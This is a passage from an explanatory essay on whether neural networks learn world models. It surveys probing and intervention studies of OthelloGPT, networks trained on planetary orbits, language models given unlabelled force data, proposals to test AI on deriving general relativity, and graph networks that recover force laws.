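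Llama-3.1-8B comes closer to this in one way, because it uses the same addition mechanism for sums, months, weekdays and hours. It correctly answered 82% of questions about counting forward from a given month by up to a year, and when it named the wrong month, it had often worked out the right total first. But Feucht and colleagues found that it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, which someone with a theory of modular arithmetic would recognise as the same problem as the one about months.

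## Networks trained on Othello moves

The modular addition network had nothing to keep track of, because each sum was separate from the last. In a board game, every move changes the position, and the position determines which moves are legal next. A player needs to know the state of the game, meaning where the pieces are now, and the rules that fix how a move changes that state. It is possible to know either one without the other. For example, a spectator who never learned the rules can still describe the position. A world model is inner structure that tracks both the state of the system behind the data and how that state changes. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that much of the work on networks that play games has looked only for the state.

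### Lists of moves without a board

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips those discs to their own colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

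The rows run from A to H and the columns from 1 to 8. At the start, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. If black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If white plays C6, the disc on D5 lies between C6 and E4 and turns white again. After these two moves, the record of the game is just "C5, C6". It doesn't include D5, where the disc has changed colour twice, or which player made each move.

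Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from records of Othello games. The network received moves as arbitrary symbols, one for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and never received the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Another copy, trained on 20 million games that never opened with C5, had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

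### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which calculates one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe like this might itself be computing the board. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, whose activations also contain some information about the moves. The low error on the trained network was therefore evidently due mostly to the network's training.

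The researchers then changed the activations until the probe showed a different board. Suppose black has just played C5, and we change the activations so that the probe shows D5 as still white. On that board, white could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. No real game reaches this position, because black's first move always turns a disc over. If the network uses the board to predict moves, its predictions should switch to these five.

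Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 on positions that it cannot. They counted as errors the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal moves that it included. Compared with the legal moves on the altered boards, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors for reachable positions and 2.59 for unreachable ones. The intervention reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The network's internal board therefore affects its output, unlike the flask network's copy of the volume.

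A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported a simpler code, based on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this code is natural because the rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or yours and white is to move. No single weighted sum can express that either-or condition, which is why the linear probes for colour had failed.

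With this code, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They could also read off which discs the latest move had turned over, and altering this information also changed the predictions, though less reliably. So the network represents some changes to the board as well as its current state. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

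### Many small rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step method in which the network updates the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. The network has only eight layers, so it can't play through a list of 40 moves one by one, applying the same rule 40 times, as a person with a board would.

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues published an interim report on this question, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Their best guess was that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is right when the new disc traps B4 and C4 against the player's disc on D4. It can be wrong when A4 was legal because of another line, and the network then needs more layers to get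 those squares right.

The second step looks similar. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. In three of the middle layers, they found units that each responded to patterns for a single move. Together, these units picked out 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such units in the middle layers lowered the probability of that move by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Other units responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is useful because corner and edge moves are seldom legal early on.

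A reader's comment on the report suggests why the network uses heuristics instead of a simpler method. A component that calculated which discs to turn over would need their current colours as input, and those depend on its own results for earlier moves. A transformer can't feed a component's results back into the same component. The heuristics may therefore reflect the network's design as much as its training. Lin and colleagues also could not rule out that the network has a compact algorithm alongside the heuristics.

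The rule for turning discs over is the same everywhere on the board. If the network applied it through a single mechanism, changing that mechanism would affect every square, as Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires. But the heuristic about A4 does not apply to the same arrangement one column over. In this respect the network resembles Evans's speaker with a list of 100 sentences, although each of the network's heuristics applies to a vast number of games.

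The network also takes shortcuts towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board. By then most of the board is full, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Altering the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so it uses the board as well as the shortcuts. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They could use probes to identify which rule an illegal move broke, but they have not yet tested by intervention whether the network uses this information.

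### Four criteria for a world model

Three years after the first Othello experiments, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed formal criteria for a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to turn the network's activations into a simplified description of the world's state. That description must also be learned, emergent, causal and nontrivial.

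A feature of the board counts as learned only if no function as simple as the probe can read it from the input. Whether a square is empty fails this test, because every occupied square outside the centre appears in the list of moves, but whose disc is on it passes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately one can guess the board from who placed each disc and when, ignoring every change of colour. With squares labelled mine, yours or empty, the guesses were right 81% of the time, well below the 99% that a linear probe reached with the network's activations. With squares labelled black, white or empty, the guesses were right 80% of the time and the linear probe only 74%, so that probe's score was no evidence that the network had learned the board.

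A world model is emergent if its state can't be read simply from the output either. The Othello board meets this criterion because many positions allow the same moves. For instance, when only one square is empty, an enormous number of positions have a move to that square as their only legal move.

The interventions show that the network's internal representation of the board causally affects its output. The paper also defines a stronger condition, causal completeness, under which the world model alone determines the output, and suggests modular addition as a possible example. The Othello network probably does not meet this condition, because it has late shortcuts and units that track the move number.

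The other conditions are there because a world model must be nontrivial. The network's representation of the board is nontrivial because a linear function can recover the board from the activations, the board isn't obvious from the list of moves, and no one trained the network to output it.

The network could meet all four criteria and still lack the rules, because the criteria cover only states and leave the effects of actions to later work. The paper also notes that the network combines its representation of the board with brittle heuristics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that such a network can learn a hidden model of both the rules and the board. The evidence for a model of the board is much better. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) also accepts that the network uses a representation of the board, but objects to the AI researcher Andrew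 Ng's inference from "world model" to understanding, because the label alone can't justify it.

### What would make a network recover the state

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that training recovers the hidden variables behind the data under certain conditions. In their setting, every variable is +1 or −1, and a solution is more complex if it has to multiply more variables together. Suppose the hidden variables are a and b. A network could represent them as a and b, or as a and the product ab, since either pair contains all the information. Computing b requires no multiplication with the first pair but one with the second, and the reverse is true for ab.

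For any single task, Zhang and colleagues prove that solving it directly is never more complex than recovering the hidden variables first. With many tasks, a shared representation can reduce the total complexity. But if the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible tasks, no representation has an advantage overall, because each makes some tasks simpler and others harder. If tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden variables are even slightly overrepresented, the simplest overall solution recovers every hidden variable, though not their order or signs, as the number of tasks grows without limit. The network's design must also make the functions that are simple for the tasks simple for the network.

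This fits the code that Nanda and colleagues found. Let a disc's colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, and let the turn be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product of the two is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The network represents this product, and legal moves are simpler to state in terms of it than in terms of colour. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover Othello. It assumes that the data and the hidden state determine each other, whereas different lists of moves can lead to the same board. It also assumes that training finds the simplest solution. And since the Othello network was trained only to predict moves, there was little pressure on it to represent discs that made no difference to the moves.

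### Retraining on random tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the inductive bias of networks by retraining them on a few examples of new tasks, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A network that has learned a world model should settle on rules that depend on the state. Vafa and colleagues used the probe on planetary orbits, Othello and a counter that moves along a line.

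The counter starts at position 1 on a line of three positions and can go right (R), go left (L) or stay (S), but it can't leave the line. The network sees only the moves. We label each position 0 or 1 at random, which gives eight possible labellings, each a small task. For each task, we retrain a copy of the network to give the label of the position where a sequence ends, using the sequences R (position 2), RL (position 1) and RRS (position 3). We then test it on SR and RRL, which both end at position 2, and on RR, which ends at position 3.

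A network that bases its answers on position gives SR and RRL the same answer in all eight tasks. It gives SR and RR different answers in the four tasks where positions 2 and 3 have different labels. A network that uses only the last move, copying the label of the training sequence with the same ending, gives SR the label of position 2 and RRL the label of position 1. Its answers for SR and RRL therefore match only in the four tasks where those two positions have the same label. It gives SR and RR the same answer in every task because both end in R.

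Vafa and colleagues turned these two comparisons into scores, with 1 as the perfect score. One measures whether a network treats equal states alike, and the other whether it treats different states differently. Neither score means much alone, because a network that always answers 0 treats equal states alike, and one that answers at random will often separate different states. The researchers used 100 random tasks with 100 examples each, and compared trained networks with untrained ones that learned the same tasks from random starting weights. Each cell below gives the untrained network's score, then the trained network's.

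| Network design | Line of five: same position | Line of five: different positions | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
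| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, training improved both scores for every design except the transformer. The other four carry a running summary from one step to the next, which suits a moving counter. The scores fell as the number of positions on the line grew. On Othello, training made every network worse at distinguishing different boards. The transformer also became no better at treating identical boards alike, even though 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves.

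The Othello scores come from a narrow sample of 210 ten-move openings, all rearrangements of one another. The researchers chose these so that networks could not succeed just by noticing that two lists contained the same moves in a different order. The scores also depend on the amount of retraining. With 500 examples per task instead of 100, the transformer's score for different boards rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its score for equal boards fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

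### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. On a line of five positions, for example, the counter can move either way from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network might treat all three as the same state. The researchers therefore split the score for different states by whether the two states allowed the same moves. For the Othello transformer, the score was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five designs scored lower when the legal moves were the same, both on the line and in Othello.

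Researchers retrained a Mamba network to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board for the task it was originally trained on.

### How both results can be true

Probes can read almost the whole board from a network's activations, but the network tested on new tasks made little use of it. This may be partly because the experiments used different networks, since the transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested had 12 layers rather than eight. But the two results would be compatible even in a single network. Activations contain much besides the board, such as the latest move and the number of moves so far. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge on the directions that represent "mine" and "yours". A network retrained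 on 100 examples can fit them using whatever features are easiest to exploit, which may not include the board.

Random labels are also a poor fit for the way the network represents the board. It represents the board square by square, so two boards that differ in one disc have similar activations, and a network tends to give them the same answer. A random task labels them as independently as two boards with nothing in common. Vafa and colleagues got quite different results with more orderly tasks. The trained transformer identified whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. For whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. What the network had learned from predicting moves clearly helped it answer some new questions about the board.

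This defence works less well for the score on equal boards. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer however arbitrary the labels are, and the trained transformer was no better at this than the untrained one. The training games may also matter. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier, 2024 study by Vafa's group in which a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems, perhaps because it had seen a far wider range of positions than strong players reach.

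## Networks trained on planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also tested their method on planetary motion. In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out how to predict accurately where the planets would be, but he couldn't explain why they moved as they did. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained their motion with a law of force. The researchers trained a network to predict orbits, as Kepler had done, and then looked for signs of Newton's law in it.

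### What Newton added to Kepler

Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when closest to the sun. He also found that the cube of an orbit's size divided by the square of the time the planet takes to go round is the same for every planet. The size here is half the ellipse's longest diameter. With distances in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the sun) and times in years, this ratio is 1. Jupiter's orbit has a size of 5.2 AU and takes 11.86 years, and both 5.2³ and 11.86² are about 141.

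Under Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Together with Newton's rule that acceleration is force divided by mass, the law implies all of Kepler's findings for light planets around a heavy sun. It also applies to things that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on the ground, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's. That comes to 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the acceleration its orbit requires. The law also gives the open curve of a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, and it explains tides, because the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.

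For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, though, Kepler's and Newton's laws give exactly the same path. Fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and following it forward gives the same predictions as calculating the sun's pull from moment to moment, so accurate predictions of such a planet can't show which method a network uses.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so a position became a pair of symbols, or tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position by training on 20 billion of these tokens.

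The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. So although the paths obeyed Newton's laws, they contained none of the evidence that would favour Newton over Kepler, such as one planet disturbing another's orbit.

The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

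The researchers then retrained copies of the network on small new tasks, as they had with Othello. This time the correct answers depended on the state of the solar system, meaning its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The retrained copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also retrained the network to predict the direction and strength of the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor.

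Finally, the researchers retrained the network on 10,000 simulated systems to predict only the size of the force. They then ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got a different formula for each. One was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and another was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). If m₁ is the planet's mass, which was at most a thousandth of our sun's, the second formula is nearly constant.

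The results are good evidence that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the predictions all came from the same retrained network. If no short formula fits a network's predictions, a search is likely to return a different bad formula for each draw.

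For comparison, the researchers used a simple learner that received the true state. It predicted the force at a new point from the two labelled points with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples. This learner contained no more of a theory than the nearest-neighbour classifier for sonar echoes did. The regression found the law because the predictions were close to the true forces. This shows that the task is feasible for a learner that has the right quantities, so it matters whether the network could have had them too.

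### Weighing a planet

The force on a planet depends on its mass, which can't be determined from its orbit. The sun pulls on a planet of mass m with force GmM/r², where M is the sun's mass. Dividing by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on m. If we replaced a simulated planet with one a hundred times lighter, its recorded coordinates would all stay the same, but the force on it would be a hundred times smaller at every point.

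Astronomers can calculate the sun's mass from a planet's orbit, using Kepler's ratio of the orbit's size cubed to its period squared. They can calculate a planet's mass in the same way if it has a moon. Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits at 0.0126 AU every 16.7 days, which gives a ratio of about 1/1,050 in AU and years, and this is Jupiter's mass as a fraction of the sun's. The simulated planets had no moons, and their masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, so no rule that used only their positions could have given the right sizes for the forces.

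Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the retraining data. One known force is enough to calculate a planet's mass, but the network didn't receive those labels again when it made its predictions. It would have had to store the masses of a thousand test planets in its weights and recognise each planet by its orbit, so the test measured its memory as well as its knowledge of mechanics. The comparison learner received the masses directly.

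The missing mass can't explain all the failures. For the planets in our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1. This removes both masses, so the scaled force depends only on the direction of the sun and the planet's distance relative to its closest approach. A planet at twice its closest distance has a scaled force of a quarter. The network still did poorly, even though the positions contain everything needed to calculate the scaled forces.

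The researchers trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses that circle a common centre. The lighter body has the larger orbit, so both masses can be inferred from the two orbits. Symbolic regression on this network's predictions gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ. This formula is wrong, although it correctly has the force growing with one of the masses and shrinking with distance.

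### Language models and unnamed forces

The orbit network had received only coordinates, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of physics text and can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave a version of the force task to three language models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with a number called the "outcome" for ten of them, and had to predict the other outcomes. The researchers didn't tell the models that the outcomes were the sizes of forces. In the published example, the outcome is 0.00002908 at (−26.06, −7.01) and 0.00002909 at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 both times. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can check that the other given outcomes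 produce the same result, then divide 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point. For the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the answer is about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, although symbolic regression returned simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network. The models could state the law, but evidently that didn't ensure they would recognise a case of it. Gopnik counted the ability to interpret unlabelled evidence as one mark of a theory, and the models mostly lacked it here. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models are now old.

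Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the models of late 2026, but newer models are much better at physics problems. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on six physics tests and found only 12 actual physics errors. Correcting the tests raised some leading models' scores to as high as 94%. Questions on such tests usually make their subject clear, so a high score doesn't show that a model would spot an unnamed force in a column of numbers.

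### Seven thousand unrelated codes

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Each of the 7,000 bins was about 0.014 AU wide and had its own embedding, which started as random numbers. The embeddings of neighbouring bins were therefore at first no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, as with the number codes in the modular addition network. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

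The published network seems to have learned spatial coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read coordinates from its embeddings, they got an R² of about 0.86. If all the bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. The probe's coordinates for a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity.

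But the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had more precise information about position than a linear probe could read from the embeddings, perhaps in a more complicated code or in later layers. Linear probes had also missed the Othello network's board until researchers found the right code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might have a nonlinear form. Even so, the awkward code may have made the force task much harder, because the network had labels for only 1% of the points, and it is difficult to learn how force depends on distance from so few examples if distance isn't easy to read.

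In small networks trained on simple waves to study how such maps form, fewer bins gave a better map. According to the paper's formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Lengthening the embeddings beyond about eight numbers made little difference.

Bins are unnecessary if the network receives the coordinates as ordinary decimal numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu's group found that this was because small errors built up. A network that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, decimal coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of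 data the group tried.

### Ellipses from a long memory, forces from a short one

Fixing the problem with coordinates didn't lead networks to learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single planets orbiting a fixed sun and varied the context, the number of recent positions a network can use. They then used linear probes to look for quantities describing the force and for those describing the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

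| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. They tried a context of two positions because, under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to determine the next one if the steps are short and the sun's mass is known. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun for which GM is 1, as in their data, and the time between positions is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199). If nothing pulled on it, it would repeat its last movement and arrive at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull accelerates it by 1 towards the centre, which shifts it by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 over this step. The predicted position is (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

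A hundred positions cover at least one full orbit in these data, so a network with the long context receives the whole ellipse and can continue it. It also made better predictions than the short-context network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which matters less when a network can average over many positions. Researchers who selected networks only for accuracy on these orbits would therefore choose the one that had learned the ellipse. Liu's group obtained the force network only by withholding earlier positions that would have improved its predictions.

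The choice of two positions also came from people who already knew the form of Newton's laws. It is a much weaker hint than building mechanics into a network, which is how other researchers had already recovered the law of gravitation. But two positions are enough only because every planet in the data orbits the same sun. They show a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so they can't determine the sun's mass. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, so a network would have needed at least three positions.

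### Whether the network uses the force

The table shows what probes could read from the networks. No one changed a network's representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed too, so the evidence is weaker than for the Othello board.

A probe could read a force from a network even if the network never calculated it as a separate step. In the example, adding the previous and next positions and subtracting twice the current one gives (−0.040, 0). Dividing by 0.04 gives the correct acceleration, about 1 towards the sun. A linear probe can do this because it involves only adding, subtracting and multiplying by fixed numbers. A probe given the two input positions and the network's prediction could work out the force from any accurate network, at least for planets that don't pass too close to the sun. The probe would be doing the calculation, as when a flexible probe on the flask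 network divided temperature by volume.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the long-context network predicts even better and its force is harder to read. The two networks do differ, and an intervention could show whether that difference affects the output. If we changed the activations in the example so that the represented force was 2 instead of 1, a network that uses the force should move its prediction another 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.940, 0.199). Similarly, if the other network uses its ellipse, changing the represented length of the orbit should change the planet's predicted next position.

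### A passing star

A test with a third body would distinguish the two networks without access to their activations. Suppose a star passes through the system, pulls the planet onto a new orbit and leaves. While the star is close, both networks should make mistakes, because neither has an input for it. The short-context network should predict accurately again once it has two positions from after the star's departure. The other network's context would still consist mostly of positions from the old ellipse, so it would probably go on making mistakes until enough of them had dropped out. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network of the Newtonian kind could cope with situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

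The short-context network has learned how one particular sun accelerates a planet at each place around it, so passing the test wouldn't show that it had learned the law of gravitation. If the sun were twice as heavy, the network would make the same prediction from the same two positions, and would include only half of the correct pull. It has no variable for mass, and nothing in its training connects the sun's pull with the pull of any other body. An astronomer who knew Newton's theory could have used the planet's disturbed path to work out where the star was, much as Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of Neptune in 1846.

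A harder test would add a second planet to the inputs and retrain both networks on a few examples. A network that had learned gravity as a relation between any two bodies should need very little data to learn that planets also attract each other. There is no reason to expect this of either network, since nothing in their training data required them to learn such a general relation. Training on planets with moons, or on planets heavy enough to disturb one another, would at least give a network data for which Kepler's and Newton's laws give different predictions.

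### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

A planet's mass has no effect on its orbit because the mass that gravity pulls on is the same as the mass that resists acceleration. This equality has no explanation in Newton's theory. Albert Einstein made it the starting point of general relativity, the theory of gravity he completed in 1915. He imagined a person in a closed lift who couldn't tell whether the lift was standing on the ground or accelerating through empty space.

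In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity by itself (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for known scientific breakthroughs in general. Hassabis's choice of 1911 would make the task easier, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, the idea behind his lift thought experiment.

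The test requires more than having a theory. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 knew Newton's theory but would have failed to derive general relativity. A network's failure would therefore be little evidence about whether it had learned the physics of 1911. Researchers could test that by asking it to apply Newton's laws to unfamiliar arrangements of bodies.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models will fail to come up with a theory like Einstein's because they have no mechanism for inventing explanations. Einstein had very few observations that conflicted with Newton's theory, so he couldn't have found the new one by generalising from data. He also couldn't have deduced its basic assumptions, since deduction has to start from assumptions, so he had to invent an explanation. Zahavy thinks language models could plausibly work out the consequences if given Einstein's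 assumptions.

Zahavy's argument rests on a historical case, not an experiment, and later events make its conclusion look too strong. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how in May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiments with Vafa, called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. The AI also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, so the result is still some way from a new theory of space and time.

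The first attempts with old texts have mostly failed. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift and described several observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it didn't develop the suggestion. Most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books.

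These failures are weak evidence about what larger models could do. A related model in *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion weights and learned from about 40 billion tokens of English text published before 1905. The models in *History LLMs* have four billion weights and learned from 80 billion tokens. Their texts come closest to Hassabis's date of 1911, but they run to 1913, when Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an outline of the new theory. Training a much larger model for the test will be hard because people had written much less by 1911 than they have now.

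A later cutoff provides more text but doesn't guarantee that all of it is old. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. 张 reports that the model's developers, Nick Levine and colleagues, found it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Historical documents are sometimes misdated, and digitised collections contain errors and stray material. In a test with a 1911 cutoff, a single misdated physics book from the 1920s could expose the model to the answer.

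## A graph network that yielded the law of gravitation

The orbit networks had no built-in mechanics, and the one that came closest to a law of force did so only because researchers had shortened its memory. Other researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation by designing a network whose parts already resembled forces. Training then determined how strong those forces were.

### Messages between pairs

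To predict how a body will move using Newton's theory, we calculate the pull of each other body on it, add the pulls as vectors, and divide the sum by the body's mass to get its acceleration. Suppose the gravitational constant is 1. Body A has mass 2 and is at (0, 0), B has mass 6 and is at (2, 0), and C has mass 18 and is at (0, 3). B pulls A to the right with a force of 2 × 6/2² = 3, and C pulls it upwards with a force of 2 × 18/3² = 4. The total force on A is (3, 4), so its acceleration is (1.5, 2). A fourth body of mass 1 at (−1, 0) would add a pull of 2 to the left and change the total to (1, 4), but the pulls of B and C on A would stay the same.

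A graph network has the same structure. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used one built from two small networks. The first, the message function, takes the properties of two bodies and returns a list of numbers called a message. The same function handles every pair. The graph network adds up the messages each body receives, and the second small network, the node function, turns the sum into an acceleration. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out that messages correspond to forces and their sum to the net force.

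A message can differ from a force, because the node function can undo certain changes. Suppose each message gives the sum and the difference of a force's horizontal and vertical parts. B's message to A is then (3, 3) and C's is (4, −4), which add up to (7, −1). Half of 7 − 1 is 3 and half of 7 + 1 is 4, so the node function can recover the net force. This works because the change is linear, and it would fail if messages were squares of forces. Two forces of 3 and 4 in the same direction make 7, but their squares add up to 25, and a single force of 5 would give the same total. Cranmer and colleagues generalise this in a rough proof that if a network is right for any number of bodies and its messages have no more components than a force, its messages must be linear transformations of the forces.

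### Force laws from simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulations of four or eight particles, in two and three dimensions, with a different kind of force in each set of simulations. The networks received the particles' masses, charges, positions and velocities and learned to predict their accelerations. Some networks had messages of 100 numbers. Others had messages with only as many numbers as there were dimensions. A third group had 100 numbers but paid a penalty for large ones, which pushed unnecessary numbers towards zero. The researchers then measured how well linear combinations of the true forces matched the main numbers in the messages. These are the R² values for two dimensions:

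| Force | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The networks' accuracy did not reflect these differences. For electric charges, the three prediction errors were 49, 50 and 52, yet only the network with short messages had learned anything like the forces. Calculating a message for each pair and adding the messages was therefore not enough to produce readable forces. A message of 100 numbers can carry many kinds of information about a particle, and the node function can separate them after the addition.

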